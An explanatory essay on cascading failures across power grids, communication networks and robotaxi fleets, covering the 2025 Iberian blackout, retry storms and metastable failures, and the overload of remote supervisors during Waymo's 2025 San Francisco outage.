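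Real grids break the model's assumptions in several ways. When a power line trips, its load moves at once to other lines. The electrical properties of the whole network determine where the load goes, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of kilometres away. Trips are not independent, because many machines respond to the same frequency or voltage. Automatic protection can also stop a cascade early by disconnecting customers.

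The most dangerous assumption to get wrong is that λ stays constant. Suppose each power station that trips raises the voltage in its region by 0.5 kV. In a voltage range with one station's disconnection threshold per kilovolt, each trip causes 0.5 more on average, so λ is 0.5 and the cascade soon dies out. But if the voltage climbs into a range with three thresholds per kilovolt, λ rises to 1.5 partway through the event, and the cascade can then grow.

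### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in what investigators called the first European blackout of its kind. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, published its final report on 20 March 2026. The causes it lists concern conventional equipment, settings and rules, not trained controllers.

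The blackout began as a voltage problem. Operators manage voltage through reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering any net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply reactive power themselves, so a grid carrying little power tends towards high voltage.

Half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to swing. The first oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and investigators traced it to power converters in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, repeated about every five seconds and was a known pattern in which large regions of the European grid swing against each other. Operators damped both by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains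 that these steps also raised the voltage, because more lines were now in use and each carried less power.

Operators had switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was briefly too low at the low points of the oscillations. Staff in Spain switch these coils manually. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, only about 58% of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

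The sequence that followed took less than 90 seconds. The megawatt figures in the table come from the slides and Power Magazine. The trade journal Modern Power Systems gives the separation times to the millisecond.

| Time | What happened | Power involved |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar units disconnected or reduced their output | 208 MW |
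| Same period | Net demand on local grids rose, partly because rooftop solar disconnected | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage | 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz tripped | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants tripped in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic disconnection of customers started | |
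| 12:33:20 to 12:33:22 | The alternating-current links to Morocco and then France opened | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France opened and the system collapsed | |

By 12:33:18 the loss was a little over 2.5 GW, including the 208 MW and the 317 MW. That is less than the 3 GW that Europe's shared reserve can replace, so a shortage of generation alone does not explain the collapse. The final loss was about twelve times as large, at 25,638 MW of demand in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

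Spanish rules had many renewable plants operate in fixed power factor mode, which made the voltage harder to control. In this mode, a plant's reactive power stays in proportion to its output. For example, a plant generating 100 MW might absorb 20 Mvar (megavars, the unit for reactive power). If it halves its output to follow a new market schedule, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, even if the voltage is already rising. At that ratio, the 500 MW reduction in the first row of the table would have removed 100 Mvar of absorption before the first large trip.

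Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but the panel found that several large ones absorbed or supplied the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules didn't specify how quickly they should respond, and they faced no penalty for falling short.

The margin between normal operation and disconnection was also very small. Most of Europe runs its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion, while its generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The US research institute EPRI (2025) reports that most Spanish wind, solar and similar plants on the 400 kV grid were set to trip after about one second at 444 kV, which is 1.11 times the normal voltage. Some plants had lower thresholds than the rules permitted, and some tripped instantly when a short delay might have let the peak pass.

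The Granada transformer tripped while the 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, well within the normal range. Its protection responded to the voltage on the other side, where the plants connected at 220 kV. An operator watching only the 400 kV grid would have had no warning of that first trip.

The panel could not determine why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caution that many clocks were too poorly synchronised to establish the exact order of events. The general mechanism is better supported than the causes of individual trips, because the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

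The blackout also prompted an argument about Spain's reliance on renewable energy. Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, told reporters that there was "no single cause" (Euronews, 2026). The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had earlier blamed an accumulation of circumstances far beyond the N-1 criterion, the planning rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one element. That description is fair but doesn't explain why one loss led to the next. Renewable plants were central to the sequence, largely because of how their owners had set them and what the rules required of them. The panel considers the remedies already technically feasible.

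### Why sensible protection made things worse

High voltage can quickly damage insulation and electronics. A solar plant that disconnects protects its inverters and can return to service later, while one that stays connected might need months of repairs. The owner loses little by tripping early compared with the potential cost of those repairs.

But the plants that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so each trip raised the voltage for everything still connected and made the next trip more likely. The fall in generation also left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

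In Germany, the first disconnections at 50.2 Hz would have eased the problem. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage that had triggered it, so staggered thresholds would have slowed the cascade without removing its cause. A plant that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises removes that cause because it counteracts the rise. The panel therefore recommended that generators switch to this kind of voltage control wherever possible, and that automatic equipment take over switching shunt reactors.

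The emergency defences in Spain and Portugal were built to handle falling frequency by disconnecting customers. They worked as designed, but disconnecting customers could not correct the high voltage and tended to raise it further, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power. According to the panel's simulations, the two countries would not have stayed synchronised with the rest of Europe even with more inertia, the resistance to frequency change that heavy spinning generators provide.

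### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents of this sort however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, so small faults can combine unexpectedly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no convenient place to stop, so there is no time to interrupt the faults. Perrow called these accidents normal because they are built into the system, not because they happen often.

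He also thought that tight coupling and complexity call for incompatible kinds of management, because tight coupling needs drilled responses under central control, while complexity needs people on the spot who are free to improvise. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, answered by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled yet had remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping duties and a habit of treating small errors as warnings. They also found that a carrier's crew followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but at busy moments whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. This suggests that one organisation can be both centralised and flexible.

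Scott Sagan defended Perrow's side in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of the US nuclear arsenal. He found no accidental detonation or launch, but he did find a series of close calls, some involving the safety systems themselves. A clean record might mean that an organisation is reliable, or only that it has been lucky. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, because it gives no accident rate that a period of safe operation could refute.

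The Iberian blackout fits Perrow's description closely. No single fault was sufficient, protective devices helped to spread the failure, and the three large losses of generation fell within 22 seconds. The carrier crews' flexibility would have been little use at that speed. In a system this fast, most of the reliability has to be in place before the event begins. Still, this accident looks avoidable, because the panel identified known measures that would probably have stopped it. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected generator trip in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before a crisis, which is close to the Berkeley approach. Other recommendations, such as keeping the operating voltage further from the trip thresholds, would loosen the coupling.

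### From electricity to telecommunications and back

A cascade can also spread beyond the system where it started. Telephone exchanges, mobile masts and data links need electricity, while grid operators need communications to monitor substations and send commands. A power failure could therefore disable communications, which could make the power failure worse.

The standard example is the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003. Italy was importing more than 6,000 MW that night. At about 3:01 a.m. a heavily loaded line in Switzerland sagged towards a tree and tripped. Its load moved to other lines, and about 24 minutes later a second Swiss line failed in the same way. Within seconds the remaining connections overloaded, and Italy was cut off from the neighbouring grids. Automatic systems disconnected some customers, but some power stations tripped as well, and about two and a half minutes after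 the separation almost the whole country had lost power.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) uses this blackout to introduce a model of two networks, such as power stations and communication hubs, in which each station is paired with one hub. A station or hub works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own network. Removing a few stations disables their hubs. This may cut off other hubs, which disables their partner stations, and the process repeats until no more fail.

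For randomly wired networks, one equation gives the result. Let *p* be the share of stations that survive the initial failure, *c* the average number of links per node and *S* the share of nodes still working at the end. A node has at least one link to the surviving cluster with probability 1 − e^(−*cS*), and its partner must have one too, so

*S* = *p*·(1 − e^(−*cS*))²

With four links per node, the large connected cluster in a single network shrinks gradually and disappears when about 75% of the nodes are gone. The paired networks fail abruptly when only about 39% of the stations are gone. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just beyond it practically none do. Dependence between networks can therefore remove the warning that a gradual decline would give.

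How well this describes Italy is disputed. The paper used maps of the Italian power grid and an internet network to illustrate the process, not to reconstruct that night. The official investigation by UCTE, which then represented continental Europe's grid operators, could explain the collapse through overloaded lines, falling frequency and generator trips. A power station doesn't necessarily shut down when it loses its data link, and many communication sites have batteries. Power failures also don't spread as the model assumes, since a station still connected to the largest cluster can trip because of a distant overload.

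Korkali, Veneman and colleagues tested how much these simplifications matter in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). They compared the simple model with simulations that included power flows and the use of communications to control the grid during a cascade. Closer links between the two systems raised the risk in the simple model, but reduced it in most of their cases when these details were included, because better control outweighed the extra ways to fail. Whether a connection helps seems to depend on whether it keeps working while the power is out, and so more on batteries and backup routes than on the shape of the network.

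In Spain and Portugal, telecommunications failures affected the recovery of the power system but not its collapse. The blackout disrupted public telecommunications across much of the peninsula. The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some local grid companies and power stations failed, which slowed the restart. Spain's transmission grid was fully restored at about 4 a.m. the next day. The panel recommended that grid operators and key power stations have voice and data links that can run for at least 24 hours and do not depend on public networks.

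## How does a burst of messages stop machines?

Too many messages can make a communication link fail even while it still has power. Some machines then stop because a command never reaches them. Others stop because their controllers spend all their processing time reading messages, or because their designers programmed them to shut down when messages stop arriving.

### The retry loop

Most networked devices resend a message if no answer arrives within a fixed time, the timeout. Networks occasionally lose messages, and a second copy usually gets through. But if the original is still waiting in a queue, the server has to process both it and the copy, so the queue grows. Messages further back now wait longer than the timeout, so their senders resend as well, and the queue grows again.

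Suppose a mobile network comes back after a failure, and a million chargers, meters and pumps reconnect at once to a server that handles 5,000 requests a second. Even if nothing goes wrong, this takes

1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 per second = 200 seconds

If each device resends every 10 seconds, together they send 100,000 requests a second, twenty times what the server can process.

The outcome depends on what a device does with a late answer. Many programs close the connection when the timeout expires, so a late answer is useless. In that case the server connects 50,000 devices in the first 10 seconds and then no more, because every request it reaches has already timed out. Meanwhile, the other 950,000 devices each add another request to the back of the queue every 10 seconds. After a minute the server has answered 300,000 requests, only 50,000 of them in time, and the queue has reached 6.4 million,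 or about 21 minutes of work.

If the devices do accept late answers, all of them are connected after 200 seconds. But by then they have sent about 9.5 million unnecessary copies, and the server needs another half hour to clear them.

Spreading the first attempts randomly over 400 seconds cuts the load to 2,500 requests a second, half of what the server can handle, so the queue stays short and hardly any device times out. The average device waits 200 seconds before its first attempt. Spreading the attempts over 200 seconds would be faster but would leave no capacity for other traffic.

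A longer timeout would also help. With a timeout of 250 seconds, the server would answer every device before any of them resent its message. But a device whose message was lost would wait more than four minutes before resending it.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Unlike an ordinary overload, a metastable failure persists after its trigger has gone, because the system's reaction to the overload creates enough work to sustain it. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the concept.

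*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced such a failure in a small simulation. The server could process 35 requests per time step, and 30 new ones arrived each step. Senders resent any request still unanswered after four steps. The system recovered from one surge in demand, but after a more damaging one the backlog kept growing even though new requests had returned to 30 a step. The tipping point should be near 140 waiting requests, because a request behind 140 others waits four steps and its sender resends it. If every request arrives twice, the server receives 60 a step and can process only 35.

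*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, one from inside Twitter and the rest from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Resent messages sustained more than half of them. Correcting the trigger was often not enough, and engineers had to reduce the load to recover. Many of the reports lacked detail and the researchers had to use their judgement, so the study shows that the pattern recurs but not how often. The cases come from computing services, although one failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted airlines and home appliances for several hours.

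Huang and colleagues also derived a load below which a metastable failure cannot occur. If overload doesn't slow the server itself, the limit is

safe load = capacity ÷ largest possible multiplication of requests

If devices may resend a request at most twice, each request can arrive three times, so a server that can handle 5,000 requests a second is safe only below about 1,667 new requests a second. With no limit on resending, no load is safe. Operators usually exceed the safe load because it is cheaper. At 4,000 new requests a second, one server is enough on a normal day, but staying below the safe load would take three. Exceeding the safe load makes failure possible but not inevitable, because a short trigger may end before much resending starts. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict more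 precisely when a service is vulnerable.

Researchers differ on how to describe the cause. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the feedback loop rather than to a particular bug or broken part. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object to the term "overload" because it describes a symptom. They argue that the server and the senders both act to restore normal service, and that the failure comes from how these actions combine and which requests the server handles first. Brooker (2021) praised the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers already knew such problems well. The four tank valves are a similar case, since each responded appropriately to an outdated reading.

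### Browns Ferry, 2006

On 19 August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a nuclear reactor in Alabama, lost both of the pumps that recirculate water through its core. The pumps' controllers had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant's internal network, according to an information notice from the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2007). The reactor's power was then too high for the reduced flow of water, which can make the core unstable, so plant procedures required the operators to shut the reactor down by hand.

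Excess traffic can disable a controller even if no messages are resent. Every device on a basic network has to read each broadcast message, even one intended for another device. The network at Browns Ferry ran at 10 megabits per second. The smallest Ethernet message takes up 672 bits of cable time, including the gap after it, so the network could carry almost 15,000 messages a second. If a controller needed 0.1 milliseconds to read each one (an illustrative figure), it would need about 1.5 seconds of processor time every second and have none left for the pump. Tests at the plant confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to make these controllers fail.

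Nobody settled where the traffic came from. The controller of a water-purification system on the same network failed at the same time. It could have flooded the network, or a flood from elsewhere could have disabled it along with the pump controllers. Information from its manufacturer suggested that the flood came from elsewhere. NRC (2007) told Congress in a letter that July that it had not conclusively determined the source. It ruled out a cyber attack because the control network had no connection to networks outside the plant.

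The reactor's safety systems worked as designed. Before restarting the unit, the plant's owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network. It also installed firewalls, which limit the traffic that reaches a device. These measures protect the controllers from a flood of messages, whatever its source.

### Two Japanese mobile networks

On 14 October 2021 the mobile operator NTT Docomo was moving internet-connected devices to a new server that tracked where each device was on the network. Some devices roaming abroad could not register with the new server, so engineers began to reverse the change. According to NTT DOCOMO's *通信障害事象のご説明* (2021), a set of slides for a Japanese panel on telecommunications accidents, a misunderstanding about the procedure led the engineers to return a large number of devices to the old server at once. These devices all registered again, and their messages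 overloaded signalling equipment that ordinary phones also used.

Docomo responded by restricting 4G registrations, but it couldn't restrict the connected devices separately. The restriction cut off about a million people over 2 hours 20 minutes. Millions more had poor service, and the incident lasted 29 hours 6 minutes. The 4G and 5G networks recovered after about 12 hours, but the older 3G network, which many phones had switched to, didn't recover until the following evening.

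Khan and colleagues report that about 2 million users had no service for more than a day. Docomo first announced 2 million but later halved that figure, and the complete loss of service was much shorter. Docomo attributes the surge to the devices returning at the same time and does not mention resending, so the devices shared a reaction but were not clearly in a retry loop. Docomo planned to give connected devices and phones separate processing capacity and separate restrictions.

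The failure at its competitor KDDI did involve resending, according to KDDI's *The July 2 Communication Failure and Our Response*. At about 1:35 a.m. on 2 July 2022, a wrongly configured router in Tama, near Tokyo, discarded registration requests. The resends overloaded the voice-call equipment there, and then similar equipment at other sites. Each registration also required a check against the subscriber database, which became overloaded too.

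KDDI limited the flow of messages to the database, but the congestion continued because some of the voice nodes kept resending too many. Engineers stopped this by disconnecting 6 of the 18 nodes. That reduced capacity, but the disconnected nodes had evidently been adding more work than they completed.

The failure lasted 61 hours 25 minutes and affected voice calls for about 22.78 million customers. It also affected weather-data collection, water meters, airport radios, connected cars and card readers on buses. KDDI does not specify how badly each was affected, and a water meter that cannot report its reading still lets water through. The list is therefore better evidence that many physical systems shared one network than that any were damaged.

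### The ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Radar and radio links had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts were reaching the network every 4 to 5 seconds. The excess traffic came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, and the network stabilised when the contractor, L3Harris, blocked both. Some radios and radar feeds kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air when the ground stop began landed safely.

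This was only 200 to 250 attempts a second, at most a twentieth of what the server in the earlier example could handle. A storm only has to exceed the capacity of the weakest equipment it reaches, and here the attempts overwhelmed older routers.

The FAA and its contractor L3Harris emphasise different causes. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had forced through the installation of a new router without knowing that its main fibre line was faulty, which set off the flood through a backup copper line (WSVN, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre. The FAA had not independently confirmed that finding when L3Harris announced it (KSL, *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified,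 contractor says*).

Both accounts could be true, and in both, a flood of messages overwhelmed the network. The FAA turned off the broadcast function on the routers involved and on about 60 similar ones. L3Harris asked the manufacturer to change the software.

The Docomo, KDDI and FAA incidents all began during maintenance or upgrades. No published account of these incidents or of Browns Ferry attributes the failure to a trained controller.

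### Controlling the load

With exponential backoff, a device doubles its waiting time after each failed attempt. With doubling alone, a million devices would all retry together after 10, 30, 70 and 150 seconds. Programmers therefore add jitter, so that each device retries at a random moment within its waiting period. In the example, the load would fall from 100,000 requests a second in the first period, of 10 seconds, to 6,250 in the fifth, of 160 seconds, even if no device got through. In the sixth, of 320 seconds, it would fall to 3,125, which the server can handle if it has discarded the old requests.

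Backoff ended the failure simulated by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, but it slowed responses. A device that has just begun a 320-second wait may stay disconnected for five minutes after the server recovers. The devices themselves must also implement backoff, and changing a million devices already in use could be as slow as Germany's inverter retrofit.

With admission control, the server refuses requests it cannot answer in time. If the server in the example kept its queue just under 50,000 requests, it could answer every accepted request within 10 seconds. It would then connect all the devices in little more than the minimum 200 seconds, even if they kept resending.

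This assumes that refusing a request takes no work. At 100,000 requests a second, refusals use about a fifth of the server's capacity if each takes a hundredth of the work of an answer, and all of it if each takes a twentieth. Admission control also turns away legitimate users, as happened to Docomo's customers.

Priority classes give urgent messages, such as alarms and stop commands, their own queue ahead of routine readings. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that handling original requests before copies could prevent the retry storm without the delays of backoff. In a long overload, however, low-priority messages may never get through, and every manufacturer has a reason to label its own messages urgent. Handling originals first also disadvantages a device if the network lost its first message.

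In software, a circuit breaker stops a program from contacting a server after several failures. It later allows a test message and, if that succeeds, resumes normal traffic. This reduces the load on a struggling server, but it can cut off one that is slow but still working. The data centres in Virginia that disconnected from the grid after three voltage dips followed similar logic. Thousands of breakers with the same settings can send their test messages at the same time, so they need jitter too.

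### Working without the network

Network segmentation divides a network so that a flood in one part cannot reach the rest. The firewalls at Browns Ferry did this for individual controllers, and the separation of safety equipment applies the same idea more strictly. The connections between segments can become bottlenecks, and a firewall that blocks a flood may also block readings operators need to diagnose the flood.

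A local controller, such as the small computer beside the water tank, can hold its last setpoint when the link fails. A flood of network messages can still disable it, as happened at Browns Ferry, where the controllers were also beside their machines. A local controller therefore has to reserve enough processor time to control the plant, perhaps by using a separate chip to read network messages.

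Designers must also decide how long a machine should keep its last setpoint and what it should do afterwards. Suppose a grid operator has told 1,000 car chargers to draw only 2 kW each because a local cable is near its limit. If the chargers lose the link and return to a default of 7 kW, demand on that cable rises by 5 MW. A default of 2 kW would avoid this, although some cars might not be fully charged by morning.

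### Commands that arrive too late

A late command can do more harm than a lost one. Suppose the water in the tank is at 2 m and an operator sends a command to open the inlet valve fully. Congestion delays the message for 20 minutes. Meanwhile, a technician opens the valve by hand, fills the tank to 3 m and closes it again. The old command then arrives and reopens the valve. The tank overflows five minutes later if no water is leaving it.

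An expiry time prevents a controller from acting on an old command. The command includes when the operator sent it and how long it remains valid, say 30 seconds, and the controller discards it after that. The right period depends on the machine. A lorry at 90 km/h travels 50 m in two seconds, so an instruction to change lanes may become dangerous much sooner than an instruction to fill a tank.

Expiry times depend on accurate clocks. If the controller's clock is 40 seconds fast, it will reject every command that is valid for 30 seconds. If the clock is 40 seconds slow, it will accept those commands until they are 70 seconds old. Numbering the commands lets a controller reject an old one that arrives after a newer one, even without a clock. But the controller can't tell from the numbers alone whether the latest command is out of date.

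Resending a command is also hazardous when the command describes a change instead of a target. If three copies of "open the valve by another 10%" arrive, the valve opens by 30%, whereas three copies of "open the valve to 40%" have the same effect as one. When a command has to describe a change, an identifying number lets the controller ignore duplicates.

Discarding late messages works for permissions to move, because the vehicle just stays where it is, but a vehicle that discards a late command to stop keeps going. Designers can instead require the vehicle to receive fresh permission every second and to enter its safe state when the permission runs out. The vehicle then stops even if the network loses every message. However, a signalling storm that delays the permissions can stop a whole fleet of working vehicles, and if they all request help, they overload the people in the control room.

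## Can human supervisors step in in time?

Control-room staff can become overloaded much as a server does, because each request takes up some of their time while the others wait. Even a whole team may therefore be too small to handle many slow failures at once. A single fast failure may also unfold before one person can respond.

### Seconds against minutes

Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to notice an alarm, two minutes to find the cause and 30 seconds to send a command, which is just under three minutes in total. That would be fast enough to save the overfilling water tank if the readings were fresh. It would have been too slow in Spain, which lost step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds after the first large trip, and in Virginia in 2024, where most of the data-centre load disconnected about 16 seconds after the first voltage dip.

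Three minutes is also optimistic. Designers of nuclear plants commonly assume that operators will take no useful action for the first 10 to 30 minutes of an accident, so automatic equipment has to handle the accident without them until then.

More time doesn't guarantee a good decision. Before the Italian blackout of 2003, two Swiss power lines failed about 24 minutes apart. According to the official investigation, Swiss operators phoned their Italian colleagues about ten minutes after the first failure and asked them to cut imports by 300 MW. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the cut was less than a twentieth of its imports and too small to save the second line.

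### Twelve people and a thousand cars

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who answer requests from cars whose software is unsure how to proceed. Imagine a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once in five hours and takes up two minutes of someone's time. That makes 200 requests an hour, so

staff busy = 200 per hour × 2 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 6.7

With twelve people on shift and requests arriving at random, only about one request in twenty has to wait, typically for less than half a minute.

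Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. Twelve people can answer 360 requests an hour, or six a minute. Each answer buys ten minutes of driving, so only 6 × 10 = 60 cars are moving at any moment. Of the other 940, 12 are receiving help and 928 are in the queue:

average wait = 928 ÷ 6 per minute ≈ 155 minutes, or 2.6 hours

The queue forms quickly. Almost 600 cars would be stationary ten minutes after the lights failed, and almost 900 after half an hour.

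Hiring enough people to keep the whole fleet moving would be expensive, because it would take about 167 of them. The existing twelve could keep up if each car needed help no more than once every 2 hours 45 minutes or so. Otherwise the company would have to take all but about 72 cars off the road, preferably before they stopped in traffic.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car also asked remote staff to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer. Three days later, Waymo reported in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but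 that a spike in these requests had created a backlog and delays.

The times below come mainly from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and the other SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The outage's start time comes from the utility, as quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2025).

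| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The main outage began |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out and met a disabled Waymo car, which delayed it by 40 minutes |
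| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher rang Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and was still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received most of its reports of cars in the way |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. A stopped car blocked a fire crew at 2:20 p.m., which casts some doubt on that claim, although one such incident doesn't show that a queue had already formed.

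Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some accounts of a later city hearing misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. That percentage would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before driving on, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

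Waymo's phone lines were also overloaded. City dispatchers called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that a passenger whose car had stopped a minute from his destination gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home. The stopped cars added to the dispatchers' work when they were already handling 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

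Waymo's driving software relies on trained models, but the published accounts don't attribute the backlog to a model's driving. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

### What Waymo changed, and what its critics wanted

Waymo now has an alert that warns its staff when requests about dark traffic signals spike. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. At the hearing in March 2026, its representatives said it had improved staffing for major incidents and, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, created a form of triage for operational problems.

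Marking a region shortens the queue, because one decision resolves hundreds of requests with the same cause. It also concentrates the risk, because if someone marks the wrong district, every car there may drive with too little caution at junctions whose lights are working. The company would need to test that case.

The number of people available is unclear. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That is one for every 43 cars if all 70 work at once, or about one for every 130 if they split the day into three shifts. SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio. A Waymo director told the hearing that the company can add remote staff as demand rises.

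Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Most of the damage in the queue example occurs in the first half hour, which supports his view, because Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

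The order in which staff answer requests matters too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He speculated that managing the queue poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rule-making. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size and that companies and public agencies test together. California had already passed a law requiring operators, from July 2026, to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

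### Other fleets that stopped

Remote staff can't help a car that has lost its connection, however many of them are on duty. In June 2022, nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, stopped in San Francisco after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by Wired. In August 2023, about ten more blocked streets in the North Beach district, and Cruise blamed a festival crowd for congesting the mobile network. According to the City & County of San Francisco's slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), Cruise's unexpected stops in general lasted from minutes to hours.

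On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, and passengers called the police, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". That could mean a fault in the cars, the network or a central server. China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

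After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco got stuck in heavy traffic and some ran out of charge, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A remote operator can't recharge a battery, so those cars had to wait for tow trucks. On 18 November at least five cars stopped in flooded streets, and Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) says that staff tried for half an hour before they managed to steer one into the right-hand lane. If help takes 30 minutes instead of two, twelve people can answer 24 requests an hour.

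### Alarm floods

Process industries had the same problem decades earlier, with alarms instead of requests. A single disturbance can cause what engineers call an alarm flood, pushing dozens of temperatures, pressures and levels past their limits and triggering a separate alarm for each.

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several units. Staff kept part of the plant running. The outlet valve on one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare system, which normally burns off waste gas and could not handle so much liquid. About five hours after the first disturbance, a pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, causing an explosion that injured 26 people, none seriously.

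In the last 11 minutes, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one about every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms between them and spent 30 seconds on each, they would have needed about 69 minutes. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that there were too many alarms, that they were poorly prioritised, and that the displays didn't help the operators see what was happening. The operators might have learned more by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out than from all 275 alarms. They had hours to respond, so the speed of the accident was not the main difficulty.

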